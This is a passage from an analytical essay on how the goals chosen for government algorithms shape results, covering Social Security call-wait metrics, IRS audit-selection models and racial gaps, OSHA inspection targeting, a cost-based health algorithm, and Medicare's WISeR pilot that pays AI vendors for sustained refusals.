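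In the summer of 2025 the agency removed most of its telephone measures from its website, including callback waits, but kept the average speed of answer. Bisignano told members of Congress that people who saw a wait of an hour and a half would "be discouraged and not call", according to a USA Today article reproduced by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025). He may well be right, but an agency that only wanted to avoid blame would have removed the same numbers. Some officials told Government Executive they feared that the agency now stopped measuring a caller's wait when the caller reached the chatbot. The audit published four months later does not support that fear. It describes the wait as measured until an employee answers or the caller accepts a callback.

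The agency's figures have since improved a lot. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the year, the highest answer rate in more than a decade and no busy signals in the last six months. Automation handled 40% of calls, up from 37% the year before. Even that small increase could have mattered, because removing a few calls from a telephone line near capacity can greatly shorten the queue.

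The Social Security Administration has used several starting points to measure the improvement, and its apparent size depends on which one is used. In June 2026 the agency compared an average of under 5 minutes in May with 42 minutes, the worst month of fiscal year 2024, and reported an 89% reduction. In August it compared 0.6 minutes in July with 34 minutes in fiscal year 2024, a 98% reduction (Social Security Administration, 2026). In October it gave the 2024 figure as 28 minutes and the improvement as almost 80%. From the September 2024 average of 12 minutes, the improvement to 5.6 minutes is 53%.

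Callbacks probably don't account for all of the drop in the average wait. If callers chose them as often as in 2025, a 5.6-minute average would mean that everyone else spent about 20 minutes on hold, far less than the previous year's 59. PLANSPONSOR's *Bisignano, Lawmakers Get Testy in Clash Over Social Security* reports that Representative Judy Chu pressed Bisignano at a June 2026 hearing to acknowledge that callbacks count as zero. The agency's August announcement gave no figure for how long people waited to be called back.

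## Tax audit and inspection algorithms rerun with different goals

Too much changed at once at the Social Security Administration for researchers to tell how much any one change mattered. They can isolate the effect of a goal by ranking the same past cases by one goal and then by another, and comparing whom the agency would have picked under each ranking and what it would have found.

Rerunning an audit algorithm with a different goal requires data that most agencies lack, because their files cover only the cases they chose to check. But the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, also audits a random sample of returns each year, almost line by line. It examined nearly 72,000 such returns for the years 2010 to 2014. Researchers can use this sample to represent all US returns, let an algorithm choose a few of them to audit, and then look up the errors that the IRS found.

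### Two tax returns and three goals

Suppose an agency is deciding which of two tax returns to audit. Return A has a 90% chance of understating the tax owed by $1,000, and an audit would cost $50. Return B has a 50% chance of understating it by $20,000, and an audit would cost $2,000.

| Goal | Return A | Return B | Return selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of an error | 90% | 50% | A |
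| Largest expected amount | 90% × $1,000 = $900 | 50% × $20,000 = $10,000 | B |
| Largest expected amount per dollar of audit cost | $900 / $50 = $18 | $10,000 / $2,000 = $5 | A |

The size of the budget also affects which returns are audited. Suppose there are 40 returns like A and one like B. With $4,000, the agency can audit all 41 and expects to find $46,000. If its budget falls to $2,000, it can audit either the 40 small returns, for an expected $36,000, or the single large one, for $10,000. It therefore chooses the small returns and drops B, even though the expected return from auditing B is five times the cost.

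Return per dollar is a sensible rule for spending a fixed budget, but a legislature can't use it to judge whether the budget is too small. It also ignores the burden audits place on taxpayers. If the agency audits the 40 small returns, about four of the 40 people audited will have made no mistake.

### Whether a return is wrong, or by how much

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used data from the IRS's random audits to train two models with different goals. One predicted whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and the other predicted how much they had understated it by. Both were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each model then selected 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate at the time, or about 1.1 million returns a year.

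One model predicted whether a return had a significant error. Only 3.5% of the returns it picked had none, and the audits found $3.1 billion in unpaid tax. The other model predicted the amount of unpaid tax. Of the returns it picked, 23.3% had no significant error, but the audits found $10.2 billion. Its audits cost about $500 million, compared with $80 million for the first model's. That increase is small next to the extra $7 billion in unpaid tax they found.

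The two models also selected different taxpayers. The yes-or-no model selected no one from the highest-earning fifth, even though random audits show that errors become more common as income rises. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on lower-income returns are easier to predict, so a model designed to find near-certain errors will mostly select those returns. The model that predicted amounts shifted audits towards high incomes, where the largest errors are.

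A more accurate algorithm made this problem worse. Black and colleagues also tested a simple statistical method similar to the one the IRS has historically used. With the yes-or-no label, the simple method found twice as much unpaid tax as the random forest, even though it picked returns without a significant error more than three times as often. An agency that chose between them by how often they were right would have picked the random forest.

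Changing the label also worked better than correcting the results. Black and colleagues tried forcing the yes-or-no model to treat income groups more equally. Under two common fairness rules, which require similar error rates across groups, the tax found by audits fell to $0.7 billion or less. A simpler rule, that audit rates must not fall as income rises, reduced the tax found by only about $50 million, but the total was still less than a third of the amount found using the other label.

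At these error rates, the model that predicts amounts would audit about 260,000 people a year who had made no significant error, compared with about 40,000 under the yes-or-no model. Many of them would have high incomes and could afford an accountant, but the audits would still burden them, and the revenue figures don't include that burden.

The goals rank differently when the limit is on spending. In another simulation, Black and colleagues gave each approach $125 million, their estimate of the IRS's average annual spending on these audits.

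| How the random forest ranks returns | Tax found with about 1.1 million audits | Tax found with $125 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | $3.1 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Expected amount | $10.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Expected amount per dollar of audit cost | Not tested | $21.1 billion |

Ranking by amount now does worst because it uses up the budget on a few expensive audits. Ranking by amount per dollar does best by far and picks almost only people with low incomes. An audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind.

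The $21.1 billion estimate is probably much too high. The simulation combines errors found in line-by-line research audits with the costs of ordinary audits, many of which are conducted by mail. A cheap letter asking for proof that a child lives with the taxpayer won't uncover everything a full examination would. The finding that cost differences push audits towards people with low incomes is more reliable than this estimate.

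### Credits or all unpaid tax

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax someone owes, the government pays them the difference. In 2014 a family with three or more children could get up to $6,143. To claim a child, the taxpayer must be related to the child and have lived with them for more than half the year.

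Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. The IRS doesn't record race, so they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. The range comes from two methods, one that tends to understate the gap and one that tends to overstate it. They checked the direction of these errors with data on 2.5 million taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in North Carolina's voter records.

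Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people. But in the main calculation, this explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Most of the gap is among claimants, because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Deliberate discrimination by auditors is an unlikely cause, because software that doesn't use race selects most of these returns. Larger errors by Black claimants don't explain the gap either. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

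The researchers reran the audit selection on the randomly audited returns, keeping the share of claimants audited at 1.45%. Some versions ranked returns by overclaimed refundable credits, and others by all underreported tax. For each goal, they ranked returns by a model's predictions and, as a benchmark, by the true amounts found in the random audits. The table uses the method that tends to understate the gap.

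| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

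Changing what the model predicts reverses the racial gap in audit rates, even when the taxpayers, training data and number of audits stay the same. A model that predicts overclaimed credits selects Black claimants for audit at 2.6 times the rate of other claimants. One that predicts total underreported tax selects other claimants at 3.8 times the rate of Black claimants.

The reversal happens because the two goals direct audits toward different mistakes. An overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, but there is no limit to how much business income someone can hide. Some EITC claimants have high incomes but report so little that they appear to qualify. These claimants owe the most, and few of them are Black. Black claimants are more likely to have claimed a child who doesn't meet the rules, with an estimated error rate of 27% compared with 16% for others. Elzayn and colleagues think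 marriage rates contribute, because someone who lives with a partner but isn't married to them can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child.

The goal explains only part of the gap. The actual difference in audit rates was 1.96 percentage points, and it would still have been 1.08 points if the IRS had pursued overclaimed credits with perfect knowledge. Errors in prediction may explain much of the rest. For example, the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father, which makes it harder for the software to confirm that the claim is valid.

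The IRS keeps its selection methods secret. It shared details with some of the researchers but limits what they can publish, so the public evidence about its goal is indirect. Government documents describe the main EITC selection programme as a way to find people who don't qualify for credits. The simulated model with that goal also nearly reproduces the actual audit rates, and actual audits track predicted overclaims much better than predicted total underreporting. This evidence strongly suggests that the IRS was trying to find overclaimed credits.

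Switching from the credit goal to the total-tax goal would also raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing such a return costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so the average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to $345. The extra tax found per audit, about $4,200, far exceeds this cost. But with a fixed budget, the IRS could audit only about a tenth as many claimants and might find less tax in total. Elzayn and colleagues therefore expect that the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants and spend more on each, at least in the short term.

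### Injuries that inspections can prevent

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces for hazards. Each year, it and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, its Site-Specific Targeting programme listed workplaces whose injury rates had been high two years earlier. When a local office didn't have time to inspect every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. The random selection was meant to allocate scarce inspectors, but it also created a large experiment.

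Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lottery to estimate what inspections achieve. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. To test other rules for choosing workplaces, they took the workplaces each rule would have chosen and compared those the lottery had assigned to inspection with those it had not. They used the difference to estimate how many injuries the rule would have prevented.

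Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results for three alternative ways to target the same number of inspections. Choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and choosing those where a model predicted that an inspection would reduce injuries the most would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

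The last of these goals is the closest to what OSHA wants. An inspection may do little to improve a very dangerous workplace, and The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* argues that the worst past records might not show where inspections can do the most good. Here, though, targeting the most dangerous workplaces did almost as well as targeting those where inspections would help most, and even a simple four-year average achieved most of the gain. Conversable Economist suggests that a single year's injury rate is noisy, so a workplace can be listed because of one freak accident after it has already fixed the problem. OSHA could adopt the four-year average without machine learning and explain it to any employer in one sentence.

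The benefit of inspections is less certain than the 9% suggests. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, reports the researchers' preplanned analysis. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, or 4% for the workplaces that OSHA visited, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Much of the gap between these figures and the 9% probably comes from workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later anyway. By the fourth year after the lottery, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces assigned to inspection and 28% of the others. The lottery therefore changed the inspection status of only about half of them, so the effect of an inspection should be roughly twice the effect of being assigned to one. The comparisons between targeting rules rely on the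 same lottery, so they are uncertain too.

A rerun also assumes that people would behave the same way under the new rule. Johnson and colleagues tested this assumption using OSHA's inspection list. Workplaces just above the list's cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Those above the cut-off that were not inspected had no fewer injuries afterwards, and there was no sign that employers had underreported injuries to stay below it. But the cut-offs changed from year to year, and OSHA told employers they were on the list only when an inspector arrived, so they had little chance to respond. Taxpayers might learn more quickly. If the IRS stopped checking claimed children, more people would probably claim children who don't qualify, and a rerun on old returns can't measure how many.

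Another possible flaw is hindsight, since a model trained on ten years of results uses information that OSHA didn't have at the time. Johnson and colleagues therefore trained models on only the 2001–2006 lists, applied them to the 2007–2010 lists, and found similar benefits.

OSHA still chooses which workplaces to inspect by the injury rates they report. It updated its Site-Specific Targeting programme in May 2025, according to ISHN's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates* (2025). Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program* explains that a workplace can now qualify through a high rate in 2023 or a rising rate from 2021 to 2023. The second route uses several years of data, but it depends on a worsening trend instead of a high average.

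### Health costs in place of health

A choice of label can also affect who gets help. Many American hospitals and insurers use software to find patients who need extra support, such as a dedicated nurse or more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its support programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

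The software was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. But at the score that led to automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients face more barriers to getting care, so scores based on cost understated their needs.

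Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

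The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group almost doubled from the first model to the last, although all three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones. A buyer comparing their accuracy might have seen little difference between them. Doctors, who made many of the enrolment decisions, corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score band, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions.

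The maker had understandable reasons to predict costs. The support programme is partly meant to save money, cost data are easy to get from insurance claims, and other developers, including non-profit hospitals and government agencies, also predict costs. An official can choose a bad label for equally ordinary reasons. But the product was commercial and the study took place at one hospital, so the study is much better evidence about labels than about bureaucrats' incentives.

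### Where the tax agency's goal came from

Rerunning an algorithm with a different goal can show how the goal affects the results, but not why officials chose it. The software would select the same returns whether officials picked the IRS's credit goal to satisfy Congress, to save money, or because they already had the data. Finding the reason takes other evidence, which is uneven for the IRS.

Elzayn and colleagues, citing a 2000 New York Times article, trace the high audit rate of EITC claimants to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans preserved the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. The deal is the earliest known influence and a good explanation of why the IRS audits so many claimants. It doesn't explain why the IRS checks those claimants for invalid credits instead of hidden income, since looking for hidden income would also have counted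 as tougher enforcement.

The law on improper payments may have helped set the narrower goal. It requires agencies to measure improper payments, and the White House budget office lists the EITC and two other refundable credits as high-priority programmes susceptible to them. Estimates of the EITC's improper payment rate are around 25%, which is embarrassing to publish every year. The rate includes overclaimed credits because the government paid that money out, but it excludes most unpaid tax on hidden business income because the government never received that money. Officials who answer for the rate therefore have a reason to care more about a wrongly claimed child than about a larger sum of unpaid tax.

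The duty to measure is well documented, but its influence on the software's goal is only a plausible inference, and nobody has shown that it was decisive. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the law in effect requires a minimum number of research audits of EITC returns but doesn't directly limit the IRS's freedom to change the number of ordinary audits. They also state that Congress doesn't compel the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

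The low cost of auditing by mail is another likely influence. In 2014 the IRS conducted 94% of its audits of EITC claimants this way. It sends a letter asking for proof and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of such audits were decided against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable, the reply was insufficient or there was no reply at all. Some of these people had no right to the credit, but failing to reply doesn't prove that a claim was invalid.

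This resembles the housing agency that could profit from accusing innocent people. The average EITC claim in 2014 was $2,122, and auditing a claimant without substantial business income cost about $23. If only 1.1% of the honest claimants audited lost an average credit because they didn't reply, those audits would pay for themselves in the IRS's accounts. The IRS may never have reasoned this way, but a system that maximised dollars recovered per dollar spent would count those lost credits as money recovered.

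The cost difference is well established, but its influence on the IRS's choices is less certain. Black and colleagues note that when they simulated selecting audits by return per dollar, the result resembled the pattern of real audits in 2014. This suggests that cost played a part, but a goal of catching overclaimed credits would also concentrate audits on people with low incomes. The low cost results partly from the IRS's earlier decision to audit poorer people by post and treat a failure to reply as an admission.

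Later budget cuts probably strengthened the focus on claimants. The share of individual returns that the IRS audited fell from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016. For people earning $1 million to $5 million, it fell from about 8% to 2.2%. Between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who conduct audits by post, but 25–40% of those who conduct them in person. As in the example of returns A and B, the more expensive audits were cut more. But the cuts can't have created the focus on claimants, because newspapers were already reporting in 2000 that the IRS was more likely to audit the poor than the rich.

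The available data may also have influenced the choice of goal. The main selection programme, the Dependent Database, draws on birth records and child custody decisions. These help to check whether a child belongs on a return, but not whether a self-employed builder reported all their cash income. An agency that built its software around the records it had would end up with the credit goal without anyone comparing it with the alternative. This would fit Wilson's view that agencies pursue what they can observe. The theory that officials maximise their budgets fits less easily, since it would lead us to expect the agency to pursue the largest debts, unless legislators reward it mainly for policing credits. The IRS's planning papers for the programme could help to settle this, especially if they showed whether officials had considered ranking claimants by total unpaid tax.

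The IRS has since changed some of its practices. In September 2023, Commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency would substantially reduce the number of postal audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits. This should spare many claimants an audit, but if the IRS keeps the same goal and ranks the smaller number of cases by overclaimed credits, it will still tend to audit Black claimants at a higher rate than others. The IRS also planned to study whether it could check more business income and deductions by post, which could make the more valuable audits cheaper. Elzayn and colleagues found similar racial gaps in returns for selected years from 2010 to 2018, but their data end too early to show whether the changes have narrowed them.

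In June 2025 the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported that the agency had lost about a quarter of its workforce since the start of the year. Choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax requires more hours from more highly skilled examiners, so these losses make it harder for the IRS to adopt that goal, even if its leaders want to.

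## Paying AI vendors a share of savings in US Medicare

The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, but Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has published the formula it uses to pay its AI vendors. Since January 2026, six technology companies have used AI to help decide which procedures Medicare will pay for in six states. A company earns money for each request it refuses, provided the refusal stands, and nothing for a request it approves.

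The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls this pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, and plans to run it until the end of 2031. The payment rule gives each vendor the objective of refusing as many dollars' worth of requests as it can without having the refusals overturned. Nobody outside the companies knows how far they have built this objective into their software. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for records about the pilot, says the public knows little about the AI systems. Even with a well-designed model, a vendor would feel pressure from the payment rule when deciding how many clinicians to hire or whether to chase a missing document.

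### Asking permission before treatment

Prior authorization means a doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay before treating the patient. American private insurers use it routinely, including those that run Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare has rarely used it. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1% of traditional Medicare's 2023 spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, needed prior authorization.

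CMS had reasons to want more checks on treatment. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by doing more. Refusing a useless procedure saves money and spares the patient its risks. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites a study suggesting that treatment by doctors and other providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. The pilot covers procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

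A doctor in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas or Washington can request approval before treating a patient or treat the patient without requesting it. If the doctor requests approval, the state's vendor compares the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules and should answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent. An approval lasts 120 days, and Medicare will generally pay the bill. If the vendor refuses and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim.

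If the doctor treats the patient first, the regional contractor that normally handles Medicare's bills suspends the claim, and the vendor asks for the records, which the doctor has 45 days to send. The vendor then decides whether Medicare should pay, and the regional contractor follows its decision. Emergency department care is exempt from both routes.

### What a refusal is worth

In CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the calculation of a vendor's pay starts with a regional benchmark. This is usually the average amount Medicare paid, excluding the patient's own contribution, for a visit in the state that included the procedure over the previous 12 months. CMS uses the benchmark to estimate averted spending, the money Medicare would have paid if the vendor had not refused to approve the procedure.

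CMS then applies a discount. Regional contractors were already denying some of these claims before the pilot, and CMS doesn't want to pay vendors for savings it already had. The discount is the share of claims for the procedure in that state that the contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The vendor receives 25% of what remains, adjusted by a quality multiplier. The multiplier is 100% for a vendor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60–84%, and 90% for one that earns less. So for each refusal that stands,

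payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

With a benchmark of $10,000 and a discount of 5%, the vendor gets a quarter of $9,500, or $2,375, before the quality multiplier.

| What happens to the request | Vendor's pay |
|---|---|
| The vendor approves it | $0 |
| The vendor refuses it, and the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal | $0 |
| The refusal stands, highest quality score | $2,375.00 |
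| The refusal stands, middle quality score | $2,256.25 |
| The refusal stands, lowest quality score | $2,137.50 |

When the doctor has already treated the patient, CMS replaces the benchmark with what Medicare would have paid for the denied services on that claim, again excluding the patient's share of the cost. The rest of the formula is the same.

The quality multiplier by itself does little to deter vendors from refusing more requests. A vendor with the highest score earns $475,000 from 200 such refusals. If refusing more requests dropped it to the lowest score, it could earn the same amount with only 23 more refusals, provided they were not overturned.

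The strength of the incentive depends on the price of the procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing a request costs the vendor $300 more than approving it, because of clinicians' time and possible resubmissions. A vendor that cared only about profit would refuse any request for the $10,000 procedure if the refusal had more than a 12.6% chance of standing, even if it thought the patient needed treatment. For a procedure with a benchmark of $800, a refusal pays only $190, so the same vendor would approve every request, including those for treatments it knew were useless. The formula therefore encourages too many refusals of expensive procedures and too few of cheap ones.

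### What the formula counts as a saving

Whether a refusal stands is a proxy for whether it was right. A refusal can stand because the patient didn't need the procedure, or because the doctor's office was too busy to argue. Under the guide, vendors can refuse requests that contain technical errors, and the conditions for payment don't exclude those refusals. If nobody corrects the error, the vendor can earn as much as it would for stopping an unnecessary operation. This resembles the IRS's postal audits, in which taxpayers lost credits because they hadn't answered a letter. But the vendor earns nothing when it dismisses a request that lacks basic information such as a valid Medicare number.

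The discount probably removes too little. Suppose the regional contractors would have denied 5 of every 100 claims, and the vendor refuses 20, including those 5. If each claim is worth $10,000, the other 15 refusals save Medicare $150,000, and a quarter of that is $37,500. But the vendor receives $47,500 (20 × $2,375), because the formula takes 5% off the payment for every refusal rather than excluding the claims that Medicare would have denied anyway.

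If a doctor resubmits a refused request within 120 days and the vendor approves it, the vendor loses its payment for the refusal. After 120 days, CMS treats the request as new, so a vendor that refuses a procedure in January and approves it in June appears to keep its $2,375, even though Medicare ends up paying for the procedure. The formula also does not subtract the cost of any care the patient receives instead, such as painkillers or a different operation.

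The vendor's payment also leaves out some real savings. If doctors stop requesting a useless procedure because they expect a refusal, the vendor gets no share of the money Medicare saves. CMS requires vendors to teach doctors its coverage rules, but a vendor that does this well will have fewer requests to refuse.

### The safeguards

CMS expected critics to object to paying for refusals. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the protections meant to discourage wrongful refusals. An appropriately licensed clinician must review every refusal, while software can approve a request by itself, so any mistake the AI makes on its own should favour the patient. But the clinicians work for the vendor, and EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

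Some evidence suggests that this review matters. In Texas, the vendor Cohere Health approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physicians review them, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physicians' review therefore led to the approval of about 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first. If these were all for $10,000 procedures, approving those 22 would have cost the company about $52,000 in payments. Clinicians who simply agreed with the software, or who tried to maximize the company's payment, would not have approved them.

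Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the relevant specialty. The vendor pays for these extra reviews. CMS says it makes only one payment per patient and service, so a vendor gains nothing by refusing the same request repeatedly. The 120-day rule seems to weaken this protection, because a refusal after 120 days counts as an initial decision and could qualify for a second payment.

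If an appeal succeeds, CMS withholds the vendor's payment or takes it back. Paragon Health Institute, which supports the pilot, argues that vendors therefore earn money only on savings that remain after appeals and resubmissions. But doctors can appeal only denied claims. A doctor who is refused prior authorization must first perform the procedure and bill for it, knowing that Medicare will deny the bill. Few doctors are likely to take that risk with an expensive procedure, so resubmitting the request probably protects patients better than appealing.

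A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and has at least 90% of them approved becomes exempt from review for at least a year. The first exemptions were due to begin in July 2026. Vendors may lower the 90% requirement but can't raise it. But the vendor's own decisions determine whether a doctor meets it, so a vendor that refuses too many good requests also keeps more doctors under review.

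CMS also audits decisions and can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot. Removal could be a much stronger deterrent than the quality multiplier. Suppose a vendor has 20 quarters left on its contract and keeps a fifth of its income as profit. Losing the contract would cost it profit equal to four quarters' income. If extra refusals raise one quarter's income by 10%, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the risk of removal would cancel the gain. But the threat of removal deters vendors only if CMS audits enough refusals to notice the extra ones and is willing to replace a company that reviews a whole state's requests.

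### Fewer procedures in the pilot states

In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, the health economist Hannah Neprash and the physician Michael Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than trends elsewhere would predict. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower.

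Neprash and Barnett also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but left out. If something other than the program had reduced treatment in the six states, use of these services should have fallen too. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the unadjusted changes. The last column below compares the first two columns.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere | Pilot states relative to elsewhere |
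|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | 18% lower |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | 19% lower |
| Services planned but left out | −2% | +5% | 7% lower |

The difference for the services left out was not statistically significant, and Levin-Scherz takes this as a sign that prior authorization caused the fall in the targeted services. This is probably right, because the fall was much larger for the targeted services. But there was also a fall in the services left out, so prior authorization may not explain the whole effect. The records include patients who weren't on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients could have been larger than these figures suggest.

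The fall was larger in the first three months than in the next three. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, perhaps by learning what the vendors want to see in a request. In that case, the long-term result could be more paperwork and little change in who gets treated. A backlog may also have delayed some patients' procedures from the first quarter to the second.

Neprash said the study can't show whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary. Finding out would require doctors with no stake in the result to examine a random sample of the refusals and of the patients who never asked.

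The study also can't separate the effect of prior authorization from that of paying vendors for refusals, because the pilot introduced both at once. Medicare's earlier prior authorization programmes suggest that much of the fall would have happened without the payment rule. Medicare's spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and varicose vein removal, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, and CMS credits prior authorization with part of that drop. An evaluation of prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in deaths, hospital stays or emergency visits. The regional contractors that reviewed those requests did not earn a share of the savings.

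### Refusals, backlogs and official warnings

Records that EFF obtained show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington state, refused more than it approved. The refusal rate is lower elsewhere. In slides for Ohio doctors, Innovaccer (2026) reports an approval rate of about 80%, which apparently excludes the 22% of cases it dismisses for reasons such as the pilot not covering the procedure.

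CMS chose these procedures on the grounds that doctors overuse them, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. If half of the requests in Washington were unjustified, refusing half would be correct. But *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) quotes a March 17 letter in which CMS told Virtix that some of its decision letters were blank or unfinished. CMS added that the company's pattern of refusals made it unclear whether Virtix was keeping to the pilot's guidance.

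CMS sent warnings to four of the six vendors between January and March. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. It had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer, whose online portal in Ohio missed its opening date of January 5 and an extended deadline of February 5. CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

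Some patients waited much longer than three days, and one request in the records went unanswered for 83 days. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously taken about two weeks to complete. A doctor in Ohio described three patients crying while they waited to hear about operations on fractured vertebrae. Doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while officials told KFF Health News that prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs (Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

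### The payment rule or the rushed launch

Most of these delays look like the result of a rushed launch. CMS announced the pilot in June 2025 and started it about six months later, despite warnings from doctors and from one of its own vendors. About a month before the start, Innovaccer told CMS that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. The company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Vendors earn nothing for approvals, so the payment rule does not easily explain Innovaccer's proposal to work for free.

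The other vendors also had little to gain from their backlogs. A vendor earns nothing from an unanswered request, or from a refusal that never reaches the doctor, at least until the vendor sorts out its records. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical decisions.

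The payment rule may still have made the delays worse. Each extra clinician costs the vendor money, and approving valid requests earns it nothing. The direct penalty for slow decisions is a pay cut of at most 10%, unless CMS goes further and withholds payments. A vendor paid for each correct decision would have had more reason to hire enough staff.

One would expect the payment rule to lead to wrong refusals, and of the six vendors, Virtix has the early record that best fits that explanation. But all six are paid under the same formula, and those in Texas and Ohio approve most requests, so the formula can't by itself explain why Virtix refused so many more. The company's software, its reading of the coverage rules or the requests it received could all account for the difference. Virtix's figures also come from the difficult first quarter, while Innovaccer's cover May onwards.

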